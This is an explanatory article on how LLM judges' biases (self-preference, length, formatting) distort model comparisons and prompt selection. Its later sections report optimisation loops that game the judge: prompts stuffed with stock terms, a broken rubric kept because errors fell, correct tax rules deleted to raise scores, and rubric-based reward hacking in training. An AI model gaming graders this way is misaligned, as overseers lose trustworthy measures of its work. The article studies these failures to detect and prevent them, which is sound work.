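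Both models moved by 16 percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues report these differences as −38% and +90%, which makes GLM-4-Flash look far more biased than GPT-4o. GLM-4-Flash's relative figure is larger because it started lower.

GLM-4-Flash may not favour itself. A judge that makes many random mistakes pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes weak models look better, and GLM-4-Flash was the weakest of the ten. If its verdicts were wrong a quarter of the time regardless of which model wrote the answers, a true win rate of 18% would become 34%. To test this explanation, researchers would have to check whether GLM-4-Flash raises the win rates of other weak models as much as its own. Random mistakes can't explain GPT-4o's result, because its win rate moved away from 50%.

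This design needs no human labels, but it measures quality by the other judges' average score. If most of them mark a model down for its style, a judge that scores that model fairly will appear to favour it.

### How the choice of judge changes the winner

Suppose the library now has to choose between two models, X and Y, from different companies. Readers would prefer X's answers 54% of the time, which is 0.16 in log-odds. A judge from the same family as one of the models adds 0.40 to the log-odds in that model's favor, about the same as the MT-Bench estimate for GPT-4. The table shows how the result depends on the judge.

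| Judge | Effect on the comparison (log-odds) | X's win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X's family | 0.40 for X | 64% | X |
| From Y's family | 0.40 for Y | 44% | Y |
| From a third family, with no relevant preference | None | 54% | X |
| From a third family that likes Y's headings | 0.30 for Y | 47% | Y |

The answers are the same in every row. With a judge from Y's family, the staff would buy the model that readers like less. A judge from a third family removes the direct advantage that X or Y would get from a judge in its own family, but it has its own preferences for length and formatting. In the last row, its preference for headings is enough to change the winner.

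A judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent either, because developers sometimes train one model on text written by another, and the resulting judge may favour the family it learned from. Yang and colleagues mention earlier research that calls this problem preference leakage. A third-family judge may also be less accurate than a judge from X's or Y's family, in which case the staff need more questions to detect a difference.

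Averaging the log-odds from one judge in each family recovers the true 0.16 in this example because the two bonuses are equal and cancel. Real judges' bonuses may not be equal. Suppose LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged pairs of equally good answers, one from each model, with the same average bias as in the study by Yang and colleagues. LongCat would choose its own answer about 81% of the time, and Claude would choose LongCat's about 73% of the time. Both judges would favour LongCat, so averaging their verdicts would leave most of the error.

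Self-preference matters less when comparing two prompts that run on the same model. A judge from that model's family gives both prompts the same bonus, which cancels out, unless one prompt changes the model's usual style. If prompt A asks for plain prose and prompt B doesn't change the model's usual headings and phrasing, B's answers may look more familiar to the judge and receive a larger bonus.

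Benchmarks that rank models from every major company may not have a judge from a family outside the comparison. Researchers can then use a panel of judges and leave out each judge's verdicts on its own family. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges. On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, the judges' average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

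A panel helps most when its members have different preferences, because those partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging won't remove a preference shared by most of the judges. A preference for Markdown could be one example. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, clearly favoured it, so a panel of those five would still have rewarded the candidate that used more headings.

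## Choosing a prompt by its judge score

Suppose the library's staff write four prompts, have the judge score all four on the same questions and keep the one with the highest score. The judge's preferences then help decide which prompt the library uses. The winning score is also likely to be too high, even if the judge's errors average zero across the four prompts, because a prompt that the judge scores too high is more likely to win.

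Economists call this problem the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. The highest bidder for an oil lease is often the one who overestimated its value the most. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the general form, the optimizer's curse, in which the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high.

### What a winning score is made of

Let a prompt's gain be the difference between its score and the average score of the prompts the staff might have written. It has three parts:

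measured gain = true gain + judge bias + noise

The true gain is how much better the prompt is by the readers' standard. The judge bias is how much the judge's preferences raise or lower this particular prompt's score. Noise comes from luck in which questions were used and from verdicts that change from run to run. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that a bias that raises every candidate's score by the same amount can't change the winner.

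If the three parts are independent and normally distributed across prompts, the variance of the measured gain is the sum of their variances. The winner's expected measured gain is then the standard deviation of the measured gain multiplied by the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty.

When independent normal parts add up to a known total, the expected size of each part is its share of the variance multiplied by the total. The staff choose by the total alone, so the same shares apply to the winner:

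winner's expected true gain = (variance of true gain ÷ variance of measured gain) × winner's expected measured gain

The expected bias and noise follow in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies this rule to a score made up of true quality and independent noise, and describes optimisation effort as divided between the two in proportion to their variances.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard deviations are 2 points for true gain, 3 for judge bias and 4 for noise. The variances are 4, 9 and 16, totaling 29, so the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The best of four prompts has an expected measured gain of 1.03 × 5.4, or about 5.5 points. True gain makes up 4/29 of this, about 0.8 points. Judge bias contributes about 1.7 points and noise about 3.1.

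The staff therefore see the chosen prompt score 5.5 points above an average prompt, but the real improvement for readers is 0.8 points. Choosing by true gain would give an improvement of 2 × 1.03, or about 2.1 points, so choosing by judge score achieves 37% of the possible improvement. Under these assumptions, that percentage always equals the correlation between measured and true gain across prompts, which here is 2 ÷ 5.4 = 0.37.

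Testing more prompts increases all three parts by the same factor. With twenty prompts instead of four, the winner's expected true gain rises to 1.4 points, its bias to 3.1 and its noise to 5.5. Readers benefit from the wider search, but the score overstates that benefit by more.

### Why more questions don't remove the bias

Using four times as many questions halves the noise. The table shows what happens to the winner of four prompts, assuming that 150 questions give 4 points of noise and the other figures stay the same.

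| Questions | True gain | Judge bias | Noise | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 600 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 2,400 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.7 |

The expected true gain rises but levels off at about 1.1 points, 55% of what is possible. The winner's expected bias grows from 1.7 to 2.6 points, because chance has less effect on which prompt wins and the judge's preferences have more. In every row, the winner's expected bias is 2.25 times its expected true gain, which is the ratio of the two variances.

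That ratio changes only if the judge's preferences become weaker or the prompts differ less in the features it favours. A strong length preference does little harm when all four prompts produce answers of the same length. If a common word limit reduced the standard deviation of the bias from 3 points to 1, the expected true gain with unlimited questions would rise from 1.1 points to 1.8.

Scoring the winner again on fresh questions removes only the part of its score that came from luck. In the example with 150 questions, the winner's measured gain would fall on average from 5.5 points to about 2.5, still more than three times its true gain. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns researchers about reporting a chosen prompt's score on the data they used to choose it. Its example ranks prompts by agreement with labelled data, so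 fresh data can correct the estimate. When a judge supplies the scores, its bias remains because it has the same preferences on the new questions.

When scores are close, luck alone can decide which one ranks first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the tasks in 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again to estimate how much luck inflates the top score. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models tied for first scored 79.2%, which was an estimated 0.9 points or so too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of the 14 benchmarks use AI judges. For those, the score corrected for luck is an estimate of what the same judge would give over many more tasks, so it still includes the judge's bias.

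In Han and Kim's contests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the voters' preference on no more pairs of models with 100 verdicts per pair than with 50.

Adding judges has a similar limit. Arbuzov calculates how much a panel would overrate the top scorer among 20 equally good models, using assumed sizes for bias and noise. One judge overrates it by 2.09 in log-odds. Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce this to 0.66, but ten whose preferences correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07. Adding more judges with that correlation never brings it below 0.89.

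### "Be thorough" against "be brief"

Suppose two of the library's prompts are identical except that one ends with "be thorough" and the other with "be brief". Readers, many of whom use their phones, prefer the thorough answers on only 46% of questions (−0.16 in log-odds). The judge agrees with readers about everything except length. If the thorough answers are two standard deviations longer, a preference for length as strong as the one Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 adds 0.32. The total is +0.16, so the judge prefers the thorough answers 54% of the time.

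The staff keep the prompt that wins more questions. The table shows how often they would keep the thorough prompt, which readers like less.

| Questions | Judge with the length preference | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 29% |
| 200 | 87% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |

With more questions, the staff would rarely choose the wrong prompt using the unbiased judge, but would almost always choose it using the biased one. The judge's score alone doesn't show that the winning prompt produces much longer answers, but tracking answer length would.

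Prompts can easily create a difference of this kind, because models follow instructions about length. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to answer briefly cut the median response of large models from 197 tokens to 78, while small models shortened theirs by only about 15%. Shorter answers can be nearly as accurate. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) added a request to write as concisely as possible and found that correctness fell by 1.7 percentage points on average, while the conciseness score rose by 12.4.

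Dubois and colleagues tried a similar pair of prompts on AlpacaEval, one detailed and one concise. For all six models they tested, the detailed prompt had a higher win rate than both the concise prompt and the standard one. A developer choosing by the raw score would have picked the detailed prompt every time. After the adjustment for length, the detailed prompt still came first for five of the six models, though usually by less. Mixtral did slightly better with the standard prompt.

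A judge can make this mistake even if it penalizes obvious filler. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler but always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding, empty elaboration to a plain answer with the same content. An instruction to be thorough is likely to produce sentences that sound substantial, so a test with crude padding could miss this preference. The result also depends on the judge, as Soumik's padded pairs showed.

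### When bias and quality are correlated

The three-part formula assumes that the prompts a judge favours are no better or worse than the others. In practice, thorough answers may really be more useful, or the judge may favour a confident tone that goes with more mistakes. If bias and true gain are correlated, their covariance enters the formula:

winner's expected true gain = (variance of true gain + covariance) ÷ variance of measured gain × winner's expected measured gain

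A correlation between bias and true gain also changes the variance of the measured gain, by twice their covariance. In the example with 150 questions, a correlation of +0.5 raises the winner's expected true gain from 0.8 points to 1.2, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.2. If the correlation is below about −0.67, the expected true gain is negative, and the staff would do better on average to pick a prompt at random.

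A positive correlation between quality and error doesn't always make a given score more trustworthy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies the same normal case and finds that greater positive covariance between the two lowers the expected quality at a given score. It assumes that quality varies more than the error, whereas in the library's example quality varies less.

Whether removing a judge's preference helps also depends on how closely the preferred trait is correlated with quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a correction that treats any link between score and wordiness as bias. The correction helped less as the correlation between wordiness and quality rose, and it started to do harm at a value between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It improved rankings on LLMBar, which includes worse answers that look appealing, but made them worse on the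 SummEval and Nectar datasets.

### Choosing among answers to one question

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible improvement picking answers with a real judge achieves. The study used 5,000 user queries from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg picked the highest-scoring answer to each query, breaking ties at random. The measure of quality was a reference score that came with the data.

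Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same query, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing by the judge's scores gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge's choice was the best answer 31.6% of the time.

The overall correlation is higher because some queries get poor answers from every model, which lowers both the judge's scores and the reference scores. Differences between queries accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Agreement about which queries are hard doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same query.

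Ties were the other problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to two answers in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example with answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 queries.

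| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same query | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns are close for every judge, as the normal model predicts. But in a separate test with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had a same-query correlation of 0.29 and achieved only 2% of the possible improvement.

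Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reveal some of the differences that tied scores hide. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer and were very easy. In a stricter test on 100 queries, GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, and the share fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3%.

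Landesberg's study is about choosing among answers, but the library wants to choose among prompts, so the 21.0% isn't an estimate of how well the staff would do. A prompt's score is an average over many questions. Averaging largely cancels random mistakes on single answers, but it doesn't remove a preference for one prompt's style. The judge could therefore be much better at choosing prompts than at choosing answers, or no better if most of its errors come from style. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for ranking whole systems.

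The staff can still apply the method. If they test all four prompts on the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions don't help to choose among the prompts. They should therefore check whether the judge agrees with people about the differences between prompts on the same question, using prompts about as close in quality as the real candidates. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

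### A judge against a perfect judge

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses a judge to select prompts. The method runs two prompts on the same questions and has the judge pick the better output. It concentrates the comparisons on prompts that might still be the best, and keeps the prompt that beats the most others. It can also add rewritten versions of the leading prompt during the search.

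To measure how the judge's errors affected prompt selection, they fixed a pool of 20 prompts for each of three reasoning tasks with known answers. They ran the selection once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and once with a perfect judge that always picked the more accurate prompt. The perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round. The table shows how the prompt Llama chose compared with the others in the pool, and how often two judges picked the correct answer when the prompts gave different answers.

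| Task | Accuracy rank of Llama's chosen prompt, out of 20 | Llama 3.3 70B correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven objects | 2 | 89% | 98% |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | about 2.5 | 85% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | 6 to 8 | 59% | 87% |

On the geometric task, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth place as the rounds went on. In the main experiment, which also rewrote prompts, the prompt chosen by the judge was 59.8% accurate on this task. Choosing from the same pool by accuracy on labelled questions gave 71.2%, which is 11.4 percentage points higher. On Web of Lies, the difference was 3.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the method found better prompts for the geometric task.

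Wu and colleagues call these errors noise, but some of them may be bias. When two prompts give the same answer, the judge decides by the quality of the written reasoning. Its verdict counts as a win for one prompt, even though the question can't show which is more accurate. In an example from Web of Lies, both prompts answered correctly and the judge chose the one with more concise reasoning. That prompt was also more accurate overall, so the judge's preference may favour the better prompt on this task. On the geometric task, the judge didn't consistently favour the more accurate prompt. Giving less weight to verdicts based on reasoning often made progress steadier on tasks where those verdicts were unreliable.

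For open-ended questions, the same Llama model both guided the search and graded the final answers against reference answers, so it might have rewarded prompts that suited its own biases. To check this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival method, SPO, and had four judges from other model families regrade the answers. Their method's lead was 0.18 points on a five-point scale under Llama and between 0.09 and 0.20 under the others, so Llama's bias alone doesn't explain the lead. But SPO also selects prompts by a judge's verdicts, so a bias that helped both methods wouldn't show up in the difference between them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour stylistic patterns that the judge scores highly.

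The judge used to optimise a prompt can also affect how well that prompt does under other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that, on legal questions, prompts optimised with a lenient judge transferred better to strict judges than prompts optimised with a strict judge did to lenient ones.

### Prompts that only sound better

A prompt that sounds like an improvement can make answers worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose instructions to simple prompts and tested them on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The three tasks, with 30 cases each, were extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. A program checked the outputs against fixed rules, so no judge's preferences affected the results.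 The table shows how many cases Qwen passed.

| Prompt | Extraction | Documents | Instructions | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Short added reminder to follow instructions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Generic rules added to the user's prompt | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| General guidance written not to conflict with the task | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

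The generic rules greatly improved extraction but cut passes on the documents task from 26 to 9, a drop too large to explain by chance. With Llama, the same rules raised the documents score from 19 to 22, so the effect also depended on the model. The checks tested for citation marks and expected terms, so an answer could fail without being false. Thirty cases are too few to tell whether a small difference, such as 26 versus 21, is real.

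A developer who picked the prompt with the highest total would choose the non-conflicting guidance for both models. But on the documents task, that prompt passed fewer cases than the baseline, 21 versus 26 with Qwen and 16 versus 19 with Llama. The library's assistant answers from the lending rules, so its staff should choose by results on the documents task, where the simple baseline did best with Qwen and the generic rules did best with Llama.

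## Rewriting prompts repeatedly to raise a judge's score

When the library's staff choose among four prompts they wrote themselves, the judge's bias can at worst lead them to choose the wrong one. Many teams now have a language model write new prompts in response to the scores, so the prompts themselves can drift towards whatever the judge scores highly.

### How the loop works

A typical loop runs as follows.

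1. A program runs the current prompt on the selection set, the questions whose scores decide which prompt stays, and the judge scores the answers.
2. Another language model, the optimiser, reads the prompt and some of the low-scoring answers, and writes several new versions of the prompt.
3. The program runs each new version on the same questions, and the judge scores those answers too.
4. The program keeps the best new version if it beats the current prompt. Otherwise the current prompt stays.
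5. The next round starts from the prompt that was kept.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the score stops rising. Some optimisers, such as the widely used GEPA, keep several promising prompts instead of one.

In many loops the optimiser also receives the judge's written comments, so the judge can influence a prompt's wording as well as its score. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, two judges were given the same request for feedback on answers to law exams. Feedback from DeepSeek-V3, the stricter judge, was mostly about things the answers shouldn't have included, and the optimiser wrote prompts full of prohibitions. Feedback from Qwen3-32B was mostly about omissions, and the prompts written with it offered flexible outlines for an answer.

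### How a small preference accumulates

As in a single choice among prompts, a bonus that the judge gives equally to every answer doesn't affect which prompt wins. A preference does harm when it rewards something the optimiser can keep adding, such as length. If the judge slightly favours longer answers, a prompt that asks for detail is somewhat more likely to win the first round. The second round starts from that prompt, and a version that produces even longer answers can benefit from the same preference again. The answers keep getting longer even though the judge's preference stays the same.

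Suppose, as in the earlier selection example, that the new versions in each round vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points and in judge bias with a standard deviation of 3. The optimiser writes four versions per round, and there are enough questions that luck doesn't affect the scores. The table shows the expected changes after five rounds.

| Average true effect of a rewrite | Judged score | True quality | Judge bias |
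|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.9 | +5.8 | +13.1 |
| 2 points worse | +10.3 | −2.0 | +12.3 |

In the second row, the judged score rises by 10 points while readers get slightly worse answers. The bias grows by nearly the same amount in both rows because it depends on how much the versions differ in the features the judge rewards, not on how good the versions are.

The second row is closer to what happens once a prompt is reasonably good. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they started from.

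The example assumes the optimiser can always add more of whatever raises the judge's score. In practice, answers reach a length limit or the judge starts to mark down the excess, so the growth slows.

### Three failures in one set of loops

Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes loops that ran for months on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. It has a single author, and most of its ten test suites have fewer than 20 cases. All the models came from one unnamed family, and each figure comes from a single run on private data. The report is good evidence that such failures happen, but it can't show how often.

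In the compliance suites, an agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A judge passed an explanation if it matched a human reviewer's in meaning. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

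Wahi doesn't say how many explanations these rates cover. None of the ten suites is a size that could produce both percentages, so the judge may have graded different numbers of explanations before and after the change, which makes the size of the jump uncertain. The unchanged precision matters more, because it shows the higher pass rate didn't come with better detection.

Another loop rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to a set of reference ratings. In one round, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced unstructured text with no ratings, and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop kept the broken prompt, and the fault was found only through a human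 audit.

In a third case the labels were wrong. A program that imported human reviews marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. One contract lacked required tax clauses, and the agent correctly flagged this, but the contract was labelled as having no violation. The judge applied the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at checking contracts.

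| What the loop did | Source of the error | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Filled explanations with stock terms | The judge's preference | Comparing the pass rate with defects found |
| Kept a prompt with no rubric | Code that invented missing ratings | Rejecting output that the code can't read |
| Deleted correct tax rules | Wrong labels | Having a person review disputed labels |

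Only the first of these is judge bias. The other two would have happened even with a neutral judge, so a team that sees a suspicious gain should check its code and labels before blaming the judge.

### How much of a gain is luck

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt also favors versions that score well by chance. After Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software directories, the judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, the rate on the other 39 was about 41%. Some of that drop may have another cause, because people rated the 15 and a model rated the other 39.

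Hu and Tang measured luck without this complication, because a program rather than a judge scored each output by comparing it with the known correct answer. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop scored them on the same selection set. They then measured the final prompt's accuracy on 600 questions that the loop had never used.

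The final prompt's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points during the loop, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

With 16 questions, one lucky answer raises the score by more than 6 points. The loop reuses the same questions in every round, so a prompt keeps a score it got by luck. Hu and Tang suggest that this may block real improvements, because a later version has to beat the inflated score, but their experiments couldn't isolate that effect.

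They found the same problem in GEPA. The table shows its reported and real gains, in percentage points, with 16 selection questions.

| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Using more selection questions made the reported gains more accurate but didn't always produce better prompts. In the Qwen loops, the larger set raised the smaller model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points but had no clear effect on GSM8K. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help over whole runs.

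A more dependable remedy is to score the starting and final prompts on questions not used in the loop. Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions, which removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The extra scoring was about a tenth of the scoring done in the loop. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small gain; doing so would take a few hundred questions.

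The fresh questions must play no part in choosing the prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning prompt's score on the reused questions from the performance to expect on new ones. If the library's staff look at the results on the fresh questions and rerun the loop until those results improve, the fresh questions have become a selection set too.

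### A loop that produced a real gain

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that researches questions and cites its sources. The score, from 0 to 1, combined a check on the answer with several checks on the citations. Language models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim.

The best prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimisation, it raised the score by 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), which is less than half as much but still a clear improvement. Two further runs of the loop gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 tasks.

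Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised questions and answers from the training tasks. This doesn't seem to explain the lost gain, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those training questions, about as much as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the rest of the selection gain was luck on a small, noisily judged set.

The same judges scored the new topics, so those results don't rule out judge bias. To check for this, Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, rescore 12 of the tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. One author also labelled a small sample of citations without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the original judge on 80% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

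These checks are encouraging but small, and an overall agreement rate can't show whether the judge was more lenient towards one prompt than the other.

Part of the score didn't depend on a judge's taste. A citation earned credit if its link led to a document in the collection, and the share of citations that did so rose from 83% to 91% on 200 of the new tasks. The optimiser also received specific comments about broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with one overall number in a smaller experiment, the average result on new topics went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. With only two runs of each kind, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a loop does better when its feedback describes the task's actual faults.

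### Which check catches which error

As when choosing once among several prompts, testing on new questions can reveal how much of the gain was luck, but not how much came from the judge's bias. A different grader can reveal the bias, but if it grades the old questions, its scores will still include most of the luck.

| Check on the starting and final prompts | Luck | Preference of the loop's judge only | Preference both judges share |
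|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, fresh questions | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Different judge, old questions | Mostly missed | Caught | Missed |
| Different judge, fresh questions | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Human labels or an objective test, fresh questions | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Held-out questions can reveal overfitting only if there are enough of them. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi treats this as the report's one defensible sign of a general improvement, but the held-out gain is a net of only two cases. A language model also decided which answers passed, so the held-out results can't show whether that model is biased.

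For the library, the most useful check would be for librarians to compare answers from the starting and final prompts on new questions, without knowing which prompt produced each answer. An objective test can do part of this with less effort. For example, a program could check whether an answer gives the correct due date.

### How far a second judge can help

A second judge costs much less than librarians, but its usefulness depends on how much its preferences differ from the first judge's. In the example where true quality fell by 2.0 points over five rounds, the first judge's preferences added 12.3 points. If the second judge's preferences were equally strong and had a correlation of 0.8 with the first judge's, they would add about 0.8 × 12.3 = 9.8 points, so its score would rise by 7.8 points even though the prompt had become worse. Its score would fall only if the correlation were below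 about 0.16.

Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a gain is real, but disagreement is a useful warning that it may not be. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of model training, checks for disagreement by regularly scoring the model with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, fixed leniency can't be the reason, because it would raise all of a judge's scores by the same amount. A prompt loop could likewise record both judges' scores after every round.

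Judges from different companies do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

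effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Two judges with the same correlation are worth 1.4 votes, and adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli measured errors on single items rather than a shared taste in style, so 0.39 doesn't estimate how closely two judges' length preferences match.

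The law-exam study shows how a preference shared by two judges could go unnoticed. Most of the gains under one judge carried over to the other. With the model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, the prompt optimised with Qwen3-32B gained 5.5 points under that judge and 7.2 under DeepSeek-V3. The researchers read the ten answers that had improved most. All ten were longer than before, and the judges didn't mark them down for it, even when they noted the wordiness. The new answers also contained fuller legal analysis, so they may have deserved the higher scores. But if both judges reward length for its own sake, testing a prompt optimised with one judge on the other can't reveal it.

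Using a judge from another model family inside the loop may reduce the problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the same loop twice on a prompt for reasoning about ethical dilemmas. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers in both runs. Haiku also judged the first run, and Grok 4.1 Fast judged the second. The score rewarded answers that named more of the people affected. When Haiku answered using the first run's prompt, the Haiku judge counted 0.80 more people per answer than Grok did. With the second run's prompt, it counted 0.46 more.

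This suggests that the first loop had partly tailored the prompt to Haiku's generous counting. The evidence is limited, because there was only one run with each judge, and Grok was both the judge in the second loop and the outside check. On answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.51 with either prompt. Both judges agreed on the direction of every change, so Haiku's leniency doesn't fully explain the first loop's gains.

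A second judge also has a blind spot if it receives the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied training, where a judge's scores change the model instead of its prompt. When the weak judge GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores on medical questions, three strong judges from different companies did catch the problem, unanimously rejecting 39% of the newly credited rubric items early in training and 65% later.

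With a much stronger training judge, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and very little was for penalising errors or padding. Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Those ratings also came from language models, so they don't establish what doctors or patients would prefer. The results do show that three capable judges can agree on an improvement because they share a rubric that rewards it.

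## Auditing the rubric

A rubric can favour one candidate even when the judge applies every line correctly. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave most of their points for things an answer should contain. During training, the share of those criteria that the model's answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share they met of the criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that met more of the "should contain" criteria also tended to be longer and to make more factual claims, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something on the list.

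### How wording turns into points

Suppose the library's staff write a rubric for questions about renewing a reserved book, with 2 points for each criterion. They have two replies to grade. The short one says the reader can't renew the book, gives the return date and explains how to reserve it again. The long one also refuses the renewal and gives the date, but it adds three paragraphs about fines, opening hours and loans from other libraries, and never says what to do next.

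| Original criterion | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is comprehensive | 0 | 2 |
| Covers the topic in detail | 0 | 2 |
| Gives thorough background | 0 | 2 |
| Is correct and polite | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the reader what to do next | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

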